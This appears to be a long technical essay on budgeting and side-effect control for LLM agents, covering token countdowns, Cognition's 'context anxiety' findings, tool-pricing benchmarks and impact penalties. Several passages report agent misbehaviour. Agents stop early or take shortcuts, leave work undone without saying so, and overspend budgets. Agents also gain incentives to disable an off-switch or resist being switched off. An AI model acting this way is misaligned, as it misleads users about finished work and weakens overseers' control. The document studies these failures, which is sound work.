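For the user, a refusal may be the least harmful of these outcomes, because it uses few tokens and changes nothing. An agent that runs short of tokens while reorganising a mailbox could leave half the messages in the old folders and half in the new ones. If it does only part of the job without saying so, the user may believe that it has dealt with every message. A developer testing the effects of a small budget should therefore check what the agent left undone, as well as how often it refused.

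Anthropic advises developers to measure token use before setting a budget. They run a representative set of tasks without one and, for each task, add up the tokens the model wrote and the tokens in the tool results. Anthropic suggests starting with a budget at the 99th percentile of these totals, then trying higher and lower values.

A budget set this way is unlikely to make an agent rush, but it may not save many tokens either. Suppose a typical task takes 60,000 tokens and the 99th percentile is 300,000. A typical task would then start with five times the tokens it needs and, as the last section discussed, an agent may treat a generous budget as permission to do more. The developer should compare token use on ordinary tasks with and without the countdown before concluding that it helps.

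The measurements also need repeating whenever the model changes. Opus 4.7 splits text into tokens differently from its predecessor, so the same text can take 1.0 to 1.35 times as many tokens. In the worst case, a budget of 100,000 tokens covers only as much text as 74,000 did before. The model also thinks more at higher effort settings, particularly late in a run. Changing models can increase token use far more. Microsoft's *Not all model upgrades are upgrades* (2026), which compared two versions of Claude Sonnet on 150 agent tasks, opens with an agent that uses 12 times as many tokens on the same task after an upgrade, even though each token costs less.

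### Context anxiety in Devin

Before it introduced task budgets, Anthropic gave some models a countdown of the space left in their context window, the most text a model can take in at once, including its own reply. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, received the size of its window at the start of a conversation and an update after every tool call. An update might show 35,000 of 200,000 tokens used and 165,000 remaining. Anthropic's *Understanding the context window* compared a model without this information to a cooking-show contestant without a clock. Anthropic had trained Sonnet 4.5 to use the count "to persist in the task until the very end".

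*‘I think you’re testing me’* (Nolan, 2025) reports findings from Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin. As Sonnet 4.5 neared the end of its context window, it began to summarise its work and make quicker decisions. It sometimes took shortcuts or left tasks unfinished when it estimated that little space was left, even with plenty remaining. Cognition called this behaviour "context anxiety", a label that doesn't require the model to feel anything. Cognition also found that the model consistently underestimated how many tokens it had left, and gave very precise figures for these wrong estimates.

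The underestimates are puzzling, because Anthropic's servers were supposed to supply the correct figure after each tool call. Perhaps the model relied on its own estimates between updates, or gave them more weight than the number in its prompt. If so, a more accurate countdown won't always correct the behaviour.

Cognition solved this by turning on a test version of the model with a window of 1 million tokens, while its own harness still limited use to 200,000. Under Anthropic's scheme, an agent that had used 190,000 tokens would now be told it had 810,000 left instead of 10,000. Cognition reported that the model returned to normal and stopped taking the shortcuts. The cap also spared Devin a surcharge, because Anthropic at the time charged double for input and one and a half times as much for output on requests of more than 200,000 tokens.

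Devin probably took shortcuts more because it seemed to be running out of room than because its prompts were long. Anthropic's *Context windows* describes a loss of accuracy and recall as prompts grow, which could by itself make an agent careless late in a long job. But Devin's prompts could grow just as long after the change as before it, and the main difference was how much room the model appeared to have. The case is an engineering report, not a controlled experiment. Nolan's account gives no rates for the shortcuts before and after, and the 1-million-token version may have differed in other ways.

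Cognition had no obvious motive to exaggerate the problem, because it was promoting a new Devin built on the same model. Marcu (2025), in *Announcing Devin Agent Preview with Sonnet 4.5*, reported an 18% improvement in planning and a 12% improvement on Cognition's tests of complete tasks. The company had to rebuild its agent to achieve these gains, which led Kellogg (2025), in *Sonnet 4.5 is not fungible*, to argue that developers couldn't simply swap the model in for another. Some of the model's behaviour near the end of its window was also useful, because it wrote itself notes and summaries more often, and these can preserve work when the harness clears the prompt.

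The drawback of this solution is that it gives the agent the wrong limit. An agent that appears to have 800,000 tokens left has little reason to save its notes before the harness steps in at 200,000, so the harness has to save them instead. Cognition concluded that developers must plan for when the model will summarise by itself and when they need to intervene.

### Whether later models still do it

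An Anthropic engineer building a harness for long coding jobs also found that Sonnet 4.5 wrapped up its work too soon, even when the harness replaced older messages with a summary. The harness had to clear the prompt completely and start a fresh agent with a written handover, which added delay, token use and more parts to maintain. The engineer then switched to Claude Opus 4.5, which "largely removed that behavior", and dropped the resets. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* makes the stronger claim that the behaviour was gone, and calls the resets "dead weight". Neither account gives a rate, so we can't easily tell how much of the problem remained.

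Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* reports one of the few measurements. Sonnet 4.5 scored 43% on the BrowseComp search questions regardless of how large a budget it had for continuing from summaries of its earlier work. Anthropic presents this as evidence about how well models choose what to remember. Either poor summaries or a tendency to stop early would produce this flat result, so we can't tell from it how much the countdown contributed.

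The behaviour also appeared in a 2026 model, apparently less often. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* describes rare cases in very long sessions in which the model suggests starting a new session, offers to hand over its work, or trims its work. The most common trigger is a harness that displays the remaining tokens. Anthropic advises developers to avoid displaying the count if they can, and otherwise to reassure the model that it has ample context left. This is also a vendor's description, but it is more credible than praise would be because it reports a flaw in the vendor's own product.

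Fable 5.1, the next version, can also end its turn before the work is done. It may announce the next step instead of taking it, or ask permission for something the user has already requested. Anthropic doesn't attribute this to a countdown, though its suggested prompt includes an instruction not to stop because the session is long.

Cognition now trusts Fable 5 to run Devin overnight, according to Anthropic's *Working at the frontier*. The article is a customer story, and therefore marketing, but the endorsement comes from the company that first described the fault.

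Anthropic has stopped sending automatic context-window counts to its newest models. Its guides differ on which older models still receive them. *Prompting best practices* lists only Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, while *Context windows* also lists Sonnet 4.6 and Sonnet 5. Developers who want a countdown on the newest models can set a task budget.

### Deciding whether to show a countdown

Anthropic offers task budgets for Fable 5 and also advises against showing that model how many tokens remain. These positions are compatible because an agent should respond differently to running out of context and running out of budget. When the context window fills up, the harness can summarise the history and the agent can carry on, so stopping early gains nothing. The developer does want the agent to wrap up when a task budget runs out. But the model is shown a falling token count in both cases, and it may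 well react in the same way.

A developer should therefore show a countdown only if the agent is meant to stop when it reaches zero. If the concern is the context window, it is better to explain what will happen when the window fills up. *Prompting best practices* suggests telling the model that the harness will shorten the history automatically, so it shouldn't stop early for lack of space, and asking it to save its progress before that happens. If the harness does shorten the history, this has an advantage over Cognition's method because what the model is told is true.

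Instructions against stopping early can also keep an agent from asking questions it needs to ask. In its suggested prompt for Fable 5.1, Anthropic tells the model that the user isn't watching and that asking for permission will block the work. The prompt makes exceptions for destructive actions and real changes of scope, but Anthropic cautions that it can also make the model less likely to ask about ambiguous requests. In *Task Success Is Not Enough*, ambiguous requests led to the most unauthorised actions. A mailbox agent with this prompt might finish the job without asking whether shop receipts count as promotional mail.

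Developers can also tell an agent when to stop without mentioning tokens. For its GPT-5.5 model, OpenAI recommends defining success criteria and stopping rules, especially for long jobs that use many tools. For the mailbox, the rule might be to stop once every sender from the last six months is on either the unsubscribe list or the keep list. This gives the agent a reason to finish without suggesting that it is running out of tokens. The rule doesn't limit the cost if the mailbox turns out to hold 40,000 messages, so the harness still needs a spending cap like Docker's, set high enough that ordinary jobs never reach it.

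## Giving prices and asking the agent to economise

A countdown shows an agent how much of its budget is left, but to judge whether the next call is worth making, the agent needs the call's price and an estimate of how much the call will improve its answer. In published tests, models often estimated the improvement badly, and many also failed at the simple arithmetic of keeping to a budget.

### When a call is worth its price

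Suppose an agent can answer a question from what it learned in training, or search the web first. Let $\Delta$ be the expected improvement in the answer's score from searching, $v$ the value of a fully correct answer and $p$ the price of a search. The search is worth making when

$$v\Delta > p.$$

If the agent has only $K$ searches for a batch of questions, it should spend them on the $K$ questions with the largest positive $\Delta$. For example, take an agent with five questions and two searches:

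| Question | Chance of a right answer without searching | Chance after searching | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 95% | +5 points |
| B | 60% | 80% | +20 points |
| C | 95% | 85% | −10 points |
| D | 20% | 90% | +70 points |
| E | 40% | 90% | +50 points |

Without searching, the agent would average 3.05 right answers. If it works down the list and searches whenever that might help, it uses both searches on A and B and averages 3.30. If it saves them for D and E, it averages 4.25, close to the 4.40 it would average by searching for all five. Searching for C makes a right answer less likely, perhaps because the results concern something else with the same name.

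A limit on calls works like a price. If a right answer is worth \$1 and each search costs 30 cents, the agent should search only for D and E, as it should with a limit of two searches. At 10 cents a search, it should also search for B.

The agent can only rank the questions if it sees them all in advance. If they arrive one at a time, it has to decide whether to search for B without knowing that D and E are coming.

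### How well models choose when calls are free

Wu, Das and colleagues (2026), in *To Call or Not to Call*, measured how close models come to the best allocation. They tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and six open-weight models with 3 billion to 120 billion parameters. The models could search the web in three tasks: writing a paragraph about each of 500 named things from real chat logs, answering 500 real user queries, and answering 314 short factual questions. In the other three, they could use a calculator for word problems with large numbers, chains of multiplications, and squares of very long numbers.

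Each model did every task without the tool, with a forced call to it, and with a free choice of whether to call it. Wu and colleagues compared the first two runs to define three quantities for each question. The model *needs* help if its unaided score falls below a threshold. The tool's *utility* is positive, neutral or negative, depending on whether the forced call raised the score, left it unchanged or lowered it. *Affordability* concerns which calls to make under a limit, and the best allocation gives calls to the questions with the largest gains.

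On the task about named things, the score is the share of a paragraph's factual claims that are correct, according to another model that checked them on the web. The percentages in this table show how often each model searched:

| Model | Never searching | Always searching | Own choice | Best choice in hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.85 (32%) | 0.94 (39%) |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.72 (30%) | 0.81 (61%) |
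| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.80 (56%) | 0.88 (51%) |
| Qwen3-30B-IT | 0.68 | 0.82 | 0.82 (95%) | 0.87 (60%) |
| Gemma3-27B | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.80 (92%) | 0.85 (59%) |
| Mistral3.1-24B | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.70 (0%) | 0.88 (51%) |
| Llama3.2-3B | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.70 (100%) | 0.83 (57%) |

GPT-5.5 searched about as often as it should have, but for the wrong things. Its searches didn't improve its overall score, which was 0.85 with or without them. Of the open models, Mistral erred by never searching and Llama by always searching.

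Searching can make a model's answer worse when it can answer correctly without it. GPT-OSS-120B wrote an accurate paragraph about the colour when asked about "Sky Blue". With search results in its prompt, most of them about the football club Coventry City, it wrote about football instead, and its score fell from 1 to 0.58. Across the whole task, searching improved 51% of this model's answers that needed help and worsened 34% of those that didn't. The model often searched at the wrong times. In a repeat with a different search engine, it searched for only 79 of the 173 things where a search raised its score, and its other 65 searches brought no improvement.

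The hindsight column overstates what a better decision could achieve. For each question, it uses the higher-scoring of two answers, which raises the average even if searching makes no difference. For instance, if two answers each score 0.8 or 0.9 at random, the average is 0.85, but the better of the two averages 0.875. This matters most for GPT-5.5, which ran with a setting that makes its answers vary, so some of its nine-point gap is probably noise.

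GPT-5.5 also made many calls it didn't need. It used the calculator on 66% of the chained multiplications, although it got 99% of them right without it. It searched on 49% of the short factual questions, although searching on 11% would have given the best result. Forcing it to search every time lowered its score from 0.65 to 0.57. The unneeded calculator calls weren't really mistakes in these runs, because calls were free and the calculator didn't lower the score, but they would be mistakes if someone had to pay for them.

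### Adding a price and a budget

Wu and colleagues then introduced a budget of \$10,000 for each set of questions and varied the price of a search from \$0 to \$10,000. They report these results only for the six open models. Before each question, the harness updated the prompt with the price, the total budget, the number of questions already answered and the number of searches so far. In one version, the harness also calculated how many searches remained, while in the other the model had to do this itself. If a search cost \$80 and the model had made 45, it had to divide 10,000 by 80 and subtract 45 to find that it had 80 searches left.

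When the harness calculated the remaining budget, most models searched less as the price rose, but they still overspent. Qwen3-30B-A3B stayed closest to its budget, followed by GPT-OSS-120B. Gemma and Qwen3-30B-IT often overspent even at prices above \$50, where the budget covered fewer than 200 of the 500 questions about named things. When the models had to calculate the remaining budget themselves, none of them regulated its searching. Supplying this trivial calculation clearly helps, but it isn't enough to keep a model within its budget.

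The prompts may also have been too weak to test whether the models could economise. They stated a budget and included the rule to use tools "only when external information is necessary", but they didn't tell the model to stop when the budget ran out. They also gave no value for a correct answer, which an agent needs to apply the rule $v\Delta > p$. A model that searched for everything it was unsure of was arguably following its instructions. The agents that Nabi and colleagues tested also far exceeded an unenforced token limit. Firmer instructions might have kept the agents closer to their limits, although these experiments can't show how much closer.

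Stating the price didn't lead the models to choose better questions, and it may have led them to choose worse ones. To measure this, Wu and colleagues added up the gains from each model's searches in the order it made them, stopping at the number the budget allowed. Four models gained slightly less when they saw prices than when they didn't. The paper's appendix is ambiguous about Mistral and Llama, but it most likely means that their gains fell considerably more. Wu and colleagues suggest that the prices may have distracted them.

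The models' searches also matched the ideal allocation poorly, and the match got worse as more searches were permitted. This is a harsh standard, because the ideal allocation uses the results of all 500 questions, while the model saw one question at a time. A sensible agent could still have saved some searches for harder questions. An agent that spends its budget on the first questions that seem to need help makes the same mistake as the one that searched for A and B.

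### Finding the cheapest plan

Many jobs require several tool calls, and some combinations cost less than others. *CostBench* (Qian, Su and colleagues, 2025) tests whether agents can find the cheapest one in simulated travel planning. To choose a hotel, for example, the agent has to establish the traveller's preferences, search for candidates, filter them in several steps and pick one. Each step has its own tool, with a random price between 15 and 25. Other tools combine two or more consecutive steps for roughly the sum of their separate prices. The agent sees the full price list and has to finish the task as cheaply as possible.

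With five steps there are 15 possible plans, once the single tool that would do everything is excluded. With eight steps there are 127. A short program could add up the cost of every plan almost instantly, but the models had to do it by writing out their reasoning. This table shows how often they made exactly the cheapest sequence of calls, and how much they overspent on average:

| Model | Cheapest plan, 5 steps | Cheapest plan, 8 steps | Overspend, 5 steps | Overspend, 8 steps |
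|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95.5% | 74.8% | 0.06 | 0.31 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.7% | 35.2% | 0.31 | 0.13 |
| Qwen3-32B | 33.6% | 6.3% | 0.11 | 0.53 |
| Greedy rule, no planning ahead | 10.8% | 3.4% | 0.27 | 0.52 |

The overspends are tiny, even though the percentages look alarming. Eight steps cost about 160 in total, and GPT-5 overspent by only around 0.2% of that. The price of a combined tool usually differed from the total price of its parts by only about 0.1, so choosing the wrong plan added almost nothing to the cost. When Qian and colleagues made the differences larger, the models found the cheapest plan more often.

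Unnecessary calls wasted more money than poor planning. On five-step tasks, DeepSeek-V3.1 overspent by 2.22 units on average, but by only 0.20 once Qian and colleagues left out runs with repeated or extra calls. The same exclusion reduced GPT-4o's average from 1.18 to 0.23. An extra call costs at least 15 units, while choosing the wrong plan typically costs a fraction of one unit. A developer who wants to save money should therefore look for redundant calls before trying to improve the agent's planning.

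Models did much worse when prices changed partway through a task without an announcement. The share of runs in which GPT-5 followed the cheapest plan fell by about 20 percentage points, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell by almost 40. In the hardest version, GPT-5 followed the cheapest plan in 34.9% of runs. Withdrawing a tool changed the best plan more than changing prices did, but it reduced performance less, probably because the harness announced when a tool became unavailable, while agents had to notice price changes themselves.

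Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Planning Benchmark*, used larger price differences. They selected 106 tasks for which five models had all written correct plans, then gave each existing tool a price from 1 to 5 and added five to ten new tools. Some new tools combined several steps at a discount. Others were traps that looked relevant but were overpriced, split a simple step unnecessarily or did slightly the wrong thing. Each model wrote a complete plan in one go, and another model judged whether the plan would work.

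Gemini 3 Pro produced correct plans for 91.2% of the tasks, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro for 89.5% each, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 for 82.5% each. On the tasks that all five models solved, Gemini 3 Pro's plans cost 12.94 on average and Claude's cost 16.15, about 25% more. The other three models averaged between 13.55 and 14.00. Sun and colleagues describe this as emerging "economic rationality", but they don't report what the cheapest correct plans would have cost, so the results don't show how close any model came to the minimum.

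Factors other than the prices are at least as likely to explain the new failures. Sun and colleagues added tools along with the prices, and in a separate test, irrelevant tools alone lowered the share of correct plans by 22.0 points for GPT-5 and 12.3 for Claude. Some failures would also be expected by chance, because the selected tasks were ones that every model had solved the first time, perhaps sometimes by luck. A run with the new tools but no prices would help to separate these effects.

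The newest model in these priced tests is Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025. Newer models may well ration calls better. One reason to think so is that GPT-6 Astra can keep to a requested working time, as described earlier. Developers should test for the failures reported here rather than assume that the same rates apply to current models.

### Predicting where help is needed

Models often misjudge when they need a tool, so Wu and colleagues tried making the decision for them. Before a model writes anything, it turns the question into long lists of numbers called hidden states. These may contain information about whether the model can answer correctly, even when it is wrong about needing help. They trained a small separate network to read the hidden states and predict whether the model would score poorly without the tool. They then ranked the questions by predicted need and gave the available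 tool calls to those at the top.

They compared this with letting the model choose and counting only its first calls up to the limit. When calls were limited to 40% of the questions, the predictor raised five of the six open models' scores by two to five points on the task about named things, and tied on the sixth. On real user queries, it helped two models, hurt three and made no difference to one. On chained multiplications, it raised Qwen3-30B-A3B's score from 66% to 82% but lowered GPT-OSS-120B's from 97% to 91%. GPT-OSS got 10% of these problems wrong unaided, and the predictor flagged only 4% of them.

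The comparison gives the predictor an advantage, because it ranked all the questions before spending anything, while the model made its choices in order. Some of the improvement may therefore come from seeing the whole batch, which a developer could arrange without reading hidden states.

Wu and colleagues also tried predicting the tool's utility directly, since the decision rule requires it, but had less success than with predicting need. Need limits how useful a call can be. If a model would score $s$ unaided and the maximum is 1, a tool can add at most $1-s$. But need depends only on the model and the question, while utility also depends on what the tool will return and whether the model can use it. Llama, for example, failed to square any of 1,000 very long numbers with or without a calculator, so the calculator had no utility despite the model's very high need.

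The predictors' accuracy reflects this difference. On the task about named things, if the need predictor for Qwen3-30B-IT were given one question where the model needed help and one where it didn't, it would rank them correctly 78% of the time. The equivalent figure for the model's utility predictor was 58%, not much better than guessing. Adding a description of the tool to the predictor's input didn't reliably help, perhaps because a general description of web search contains little information about what a particular search will find.

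A developer using a model through a company's service, as with GPT-5.5, usually can't read its hidden states. Wu and colleagues also tested a substitute that uses only the text of the question. It did worse than the need predictor for all six open models on the task about named things, and worse than most of the models' own choices. With a closed model, it may be more practical to run a sample of typical questions with and without the tool to see which types benefit.

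### Leaving the arithmetic to the harness

These results suggest that the harness should do any calculation that a program can do exactly. It can convert prices and spending into a number of remaining calls, the only help that made most of the open models respond to cost. If several tools can do the same job, it can add up the cost of each alternative and offer the agent only the cheapest. If a price changes, it can recalculate the plan, or at least report the new price in the tool feedback.

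The harness should also refuse calls once the budget is spent, because several models kept searching after that. A hard cap limits the bill but doesn't help the agent choose which questions to search for. When Wu and colleagues counted only the searches that fitted within a limit of 20% of the number of questions, Qwen3-30B-IT scored 0.71 on the task about named things, against 0.68 with no searches. Allocating the same number of searches by predicted need raised the score to 0.73. If all the questions are known at the start, the developer can have the agent draft every answer, then search for the weakest ones. If they arrive over time, the harness could release the budget in instalments, such as 20 searches for every 100 questions, so that early questions can't use it all. Wu and colleagues didn't test either arrangement.

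The developer still has to decide what a correct answer is worth, because the harness can't otherwise tell whether the limit is sensible.

All of these tests measured accuracy and spending with tools that could do no damage. Choosing the cheapest plan is riskier when tools can do damage, because combined tools often cost less by skipping the pause between steps. In the travel tests, combining a search with a filter gave the same result as running them separately. In the mailbox example, however, the cheapest plan would be a single tool that finds and deletes promotional mail, so the agent would never see the boarding pass. Before comparing prices, the harness should therefore rule out any plan that skips a required check.

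## Putting a number on side effects

A program can add up what an agent spends, but there is no ready-made number for the harm done by a side effect such as deleting a boarding pass. In the late 2010s, researchers tried to provide one with impact penalties, which penalise an agent during training for changing its surroundings, without listing which changes are bad. The penalties prevented some damage in small simulated worlds, but they also stopped some agents from doing their tasks and led others to interfere with things they should have left alone. Recent work on language models uses only parts of the idea.

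### Why there is no price list

A developer who trains a robot to carry a box across a room can subtract points for breaking a vase in its way. She would also need penalties for disturbing the lamp, the wet paint and the sleeping cat, and a new list of penalties for each room. This is a version of an old difficulty in AI called the frame problem, which is that a full description of a task has to cover everything that should stay the same as well as what should change.

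A ban on irreversible changes would be too strict. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, compare an agent that walks through a vase to save time with one that breaks eggs to make an omelette. Neither can undo the breakage, but the omelette requires it and the walk doesn't. They therefore use a penalty, which can outweigh a few seconds saved without outweighing the reward for an omelette. At each step the agent receives

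$$r(s_t, a_t) - \beta \, d(s_{t+1}; s'_{t+1}).$$

Here $s_t$ is the state of the world at step $t$, $a_t$ is the agent's action and $r$ is the reward for the task. The baseline $s'_{t+1}$ is a comparison state, such as the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing. The function $d$ measures how far the actual state is from the baseline, and $\beta$ is the weight on the penalty.

### Two ways to measure a change

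Krakovna and colleagues measure a change by what it puts out of reach. The reachability of state $y$ from state $x$ is

$$R(x;y) = \max_\pi \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma_r^{N_\pi(x;y)}\big],$$

where $\pi$ is a way of acting, $N_\pi(x;y)$ is the number of steps it takes to get from $x$ to $y$, $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over chance events, and $\gamma_r$ is a discount between 0 and 1. With $\gamma_r = 0.99$, a state ten steps away has a reachability of about 0.90. With $\gamma_r = 1$, distance doesn't matter, and in a world without chance events $R$ is 1 if the agent can get there at all and 0 if it can't. Relative reachability is then

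$$d(s_t; s'_t) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max\big(0,\; R(s'_t; x_i) - R(s_t; x_i)\big),$$

where $x_1, \dots, x_n$ are all the possible states of the world. It is the average loss of reachability compared with the baseline, and gains count as zero.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replaced states with goals. Their method, attainable utility preservation, gives the agent a set of auxiliary reward functions $R_1, \dots, R_N$, which stand for other things someone might want done. Let $Q_i(s,a)$ be the most reward of type $i$ the agent could expect if it took action $a$ in state $s$ and then pursued that goal as well as possible. With $\varnothing$ for doing nothing, $R$ for the task's own reward and $\lambda$ for the weight, the agent receives

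$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda\,\frac{\sum_i |Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}.$$

The numerator adds up how much the action changes the agent's ability to pursue each goal. The denominator is the agent's total ability to pursue those goals if it does nothing, which keeps the penalty on a similar scale across situations.

The vertical bars mean that the penalty applies to gains in the agent's ability as well as losses. This matters when an agent is about to be switched off. Disabling the switch would make the agent better able to pursue almost any goal, so a penalty on losses alone would not apply. Krakovna and colleagues point out a drawback, which is that the agent is also penalised for improvements people would welcome.

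### A box and a corner

The following grid is modelled on one of Krakovna and colleagues' tests. The agent (A) has to reach the goal (G), a box (B) stands in its way, and # marks a wall. The agent can push the box but not pull it. It earns 50 points for reaching the goal and loses 1 for each move.

```
######
# A###
# B  #
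##   #
### G#
######
```

The quickest route takes five moves and starts by pushing the box down into a corner, where it is permanently stuck. A seven-move route goes around to the left and pushes the box to the right instead. Without a penalty, the five-move route scores 45 and the seven-move route scores 43.

For simplicity, this calculation counts only the positions of the box, ignores distance, and penalises each push once, when the agent makes it. Before any push, the agent could get the box to six squares, including the one the box is on. After the downward push, only the corner remains, so the loss is 5/6. After the push to the right, the agent can walk round the box and push it back, so five squares remain and the loss is 1/6. Attainable utility preservation gives the same fractions if there are six auxiliary goals, one for having the box on each square.

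| Weight $\beta$ | Quick route: $45 - \frac{5}{6}\beta$ | Careful route: $43 - \frac{1}{6}\beta$ | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45.0 | 43.0 | Quick |
| 1 | 44.2 | 42.8 | Quick |
| 3 | 42.5 | 42.5 | Tie |
| 6 | 40.0 | 42.0 | Careful |
| 300 | −205.0 | −7.0 | Stay still |

The last row assumes that staying still scores 0. The penalty therefore works for any weight between 3 and 258. This range is wide, but its limits depend on the rewards and the layout.

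A simpler measure, which penalises the agent by 1 whenever it can't restore the exact starting state, fails here at every weight. The agent can push the box back from the right, but this leaves it on the wrong side of the box, unable to return to where it began. Both routes therefore incur the full penalty, and the agent takes the quick one. The measure also gives the same penalty for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred, because either makes the starting state impossible to restore.

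### Choosing a baseline

Using the starting state as the baseline, the obvious choice, means penalising the agent even for changes it didn't cause. In Krakovna and colleagues' Sushi test, a conveyor belt carries a dish to a hungry customer. Once the customer eats the dish, the change is irreversible, so an agent penalised for departures from the starting state has a reason to take the dish off the belt. An agent managing a mailbox might block incoming mail for the same reason.

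Comparing the world with one in which the agent never acted removes that incentive, because the customer eats the dish in both. But it creates another problem, which researchers call offsetting. In the Vase test, the agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it falls and breaks. The vase breaks in the world where the agent never acted, so the agent is penalised for as long as the vase stays intact. It can score higher by collecting the reward and then putting the vase back on the belt to break. Similarly, a mailbox agent might unsubscribe its owner from a newsletter, then subscribe her again.

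Turner and colleagues' stepwise baseline is what would have happened if the agent had done nothing for just the latest step. The agent is penalised for each action only once, so it has no reason to undo its work later. But a comparison over one step misses delayed effects. If the agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still intact a moment later, and by the time it breaks, it would have broken even if the agent had done nothing in the latest step. The comparison would also miss a mail rule that starts deleting an airline's messages next month.

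The remedy is to simulate both worlds further into the future, with the agent idle, and compare the results. This requires a good model of the world, and it can remove a reason for the agent to prevent damage it has set in motion. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) describes an agent that opens the front door to go shopping. If the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase. The agent receives the penalty for the vase as soon as it opens the door, and closing the door afterwards does not cancel the penalty.

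Doing nothing can also be a poor standard of safety. On a winding road, a car whose driver does nothing will crash, so an agent whose driving is compared with that outcome wouldn't be penalised for spilling coffee on the seats.

*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) proposes rewarding the agent for keeping possible future tasks achievable, in a way that gives it no reason to interfere with changes it didn't cause. To prevent harmful offsetting, the proposal also relies on rewarding the agent for as long as its task stays completed. Lindner and colleagues object that this continuing reward gives the agent a reason to resist being switched off.

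### Results in small grids

Krakovna and colleagues trained simple learning agents with each combination of baseline and measure. They scored the desired behaviour as 1 and the unwanted behaviour as 0. These are the results for discounted relative reachability:

| Test | No penalty | Starting state | Never acted | Idle for one step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi | 0.8 | 0 | Near 1 | Near 1 |
| Vase | 0.98 | High | 0 | High |
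| Box | 0 | Near 1 | Near 1 | Near 1 |

Only the Box test shows a penalty preventing damage. The agent without a penalty already did well on the other two tests, which check whether a penalty introduces new faults. The researchers also chose each weight from eight values between 0.1 and 300 using the score they hid from the agent. The results therefore show that a good weight existed, but a developer without such a score might not find it.

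Turner and colleagues tested agents in five grid worlds, each with a different possible side effect: trapping a box, bumping into a person, disabling the agent's off-switch, putting a rescued vase back on a belt, or stopping a pallet on its way to someone. An ordinary learning agent passed two of the tests, relative reachability with the never-acted baseline passed three, and the full version of attainable utility preservation passed all five. The full version had a perfect model of its world. A version without such a model failed the off-switch test because it missed the delayed effect.

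Five auxiliary goals were enough in these tests, even though they were random and so contained no information about what the designers wanted. Turner and colleagues attribute this to many goals depending on the same things. For example, broken factory equipment makes it harder to produce any kind of widget, so an agent that protects its ability to pursue a few arbitrary goals tends to protect the equipment too.

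The weight $\lambda$ still mattered, because the agent never finished when $\lambda$ was above 1. Reaching the goal ended the run, and the agent could pursue nothing else afterwards, so the penalty fraction was 1 and the reward for finishing was $1 - \lambda$.

### SafeLife

*SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) is a harder test built on Conway's Game of Life, in which each cell of a grid lives or dies depending on its neighbours, so a small disturbance can spread. The agent earns points for building patterns or removing red ones, then heads for an exit. It earns no points for fragile green patterns. A separate score, hidden from the agent, compares the final green patterns with those that would have existed if the agent had never acted.

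Wainwright and Eckersley tried a crude penalty for every cell that differed from its initial value, as a starting point for other researchers. Performance on the first two tasks below is the share of possible points earned, and on the last task it is the share of runs in which the agent found the exit.

| Task | Weight | Performance | Damage to green patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build patterns | 0 | 0.48 | 0.35 |
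| | 1 | 0.42 | 0.21 |
| | 2 | 0.27 | 0.13 |
| Remove patterns | 0 | 0.76 | 0.27 |
| | 1 | 0.70 | 0.19 |
| | 2 | 0.53 | 0.10 |
| Find the exit | 0 | 64.0% | 0.62 |
| | 0.1 | 6.7% | 0.65 |
| | 0.2 | 3.4% | 0.75 |

In the first two tasks, a moderate penalty reduced the damage with only a modest loss of task performance. In the exit task, which included moving patterns, even a small penalty almost stopped the agent from finishing and didn't reduce the damage. In removal levels with yellow patterns that kept growing back, a penalty weight of 0.5 raised the disruption of those patterns from 0.09 to 0.91. This was the sushi problem on a larger scale, as the agent destroyed new growth to bring the grid closer to its starting state.

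In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) then tried attainable utility preservation in SafeLife with a single auxiliary goal. They trained a small network to compress each view of the grid into one number, and the goal was to make that number large. On an easy building task, the agent caused 27.8% as much damage as an agent without a penalty. With more green patterns to avoid, it caused 63% as much damage and earned less reward. With randomly appearing patterns, it caused 39% as much damage and earned 111% as much reward. On a removal task, it still caused about three quarters as much damage.

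These results are impressive for a goal that had nothing to do with green patterns, but they varied widely between tasks. The crude penalty prevented more damage on two of the three still tasks, but agents trained with it usually earned no reward when patterns appeared at random. Turner and colleagues tested the agents on their training levels, and damage tended to rise as the number of levels grew. Raising the weight far enough made the agent stop moving.

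### Objections and replies

An impact penalty saves designers from having to list bad changes, but someone still has to decide what counts as a large change. Lindner and colleagues imagine an agent that runs a chemical plant and is penalised for each kilogram of waste. It may choose a reaction that produces a little toxic waste over one that produces a lot of harmless oxygen. Adjusting the size of the penalty doesn't solve this, because a penalty high enough to prevent the toxic waste would also shut down the plant. The usual reply is to give more weight to the states or goals people care about, perhaps by learning them from human feedback. That would probably help, but it brings back much of the work the penalty was meant to avoid.

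A penalty's effect also depends on whose options it protects. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) objects that attainable utility preservation and the future-task reward protect the agent's own options. In a shared world, this often protects other people's options too. For example, if an agent permanently deletes a boarding pass, neither the agent nor the pass's owner can retrieve it. But an agent that emails a salary list to the wrong person can still do everything it could do before, so a penalty based on its ability to manage the mailbox might not register the harm.

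Osogami's objection is that these measures need to observe the state of the world, which an agent on the open internet can't do. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, offers a theoretical reply. The agent compares what it believes before and after an action:

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\big|\bar u_i^{\,\text{after}} - \bar u_i^{\,\text{before}}\big|,$$

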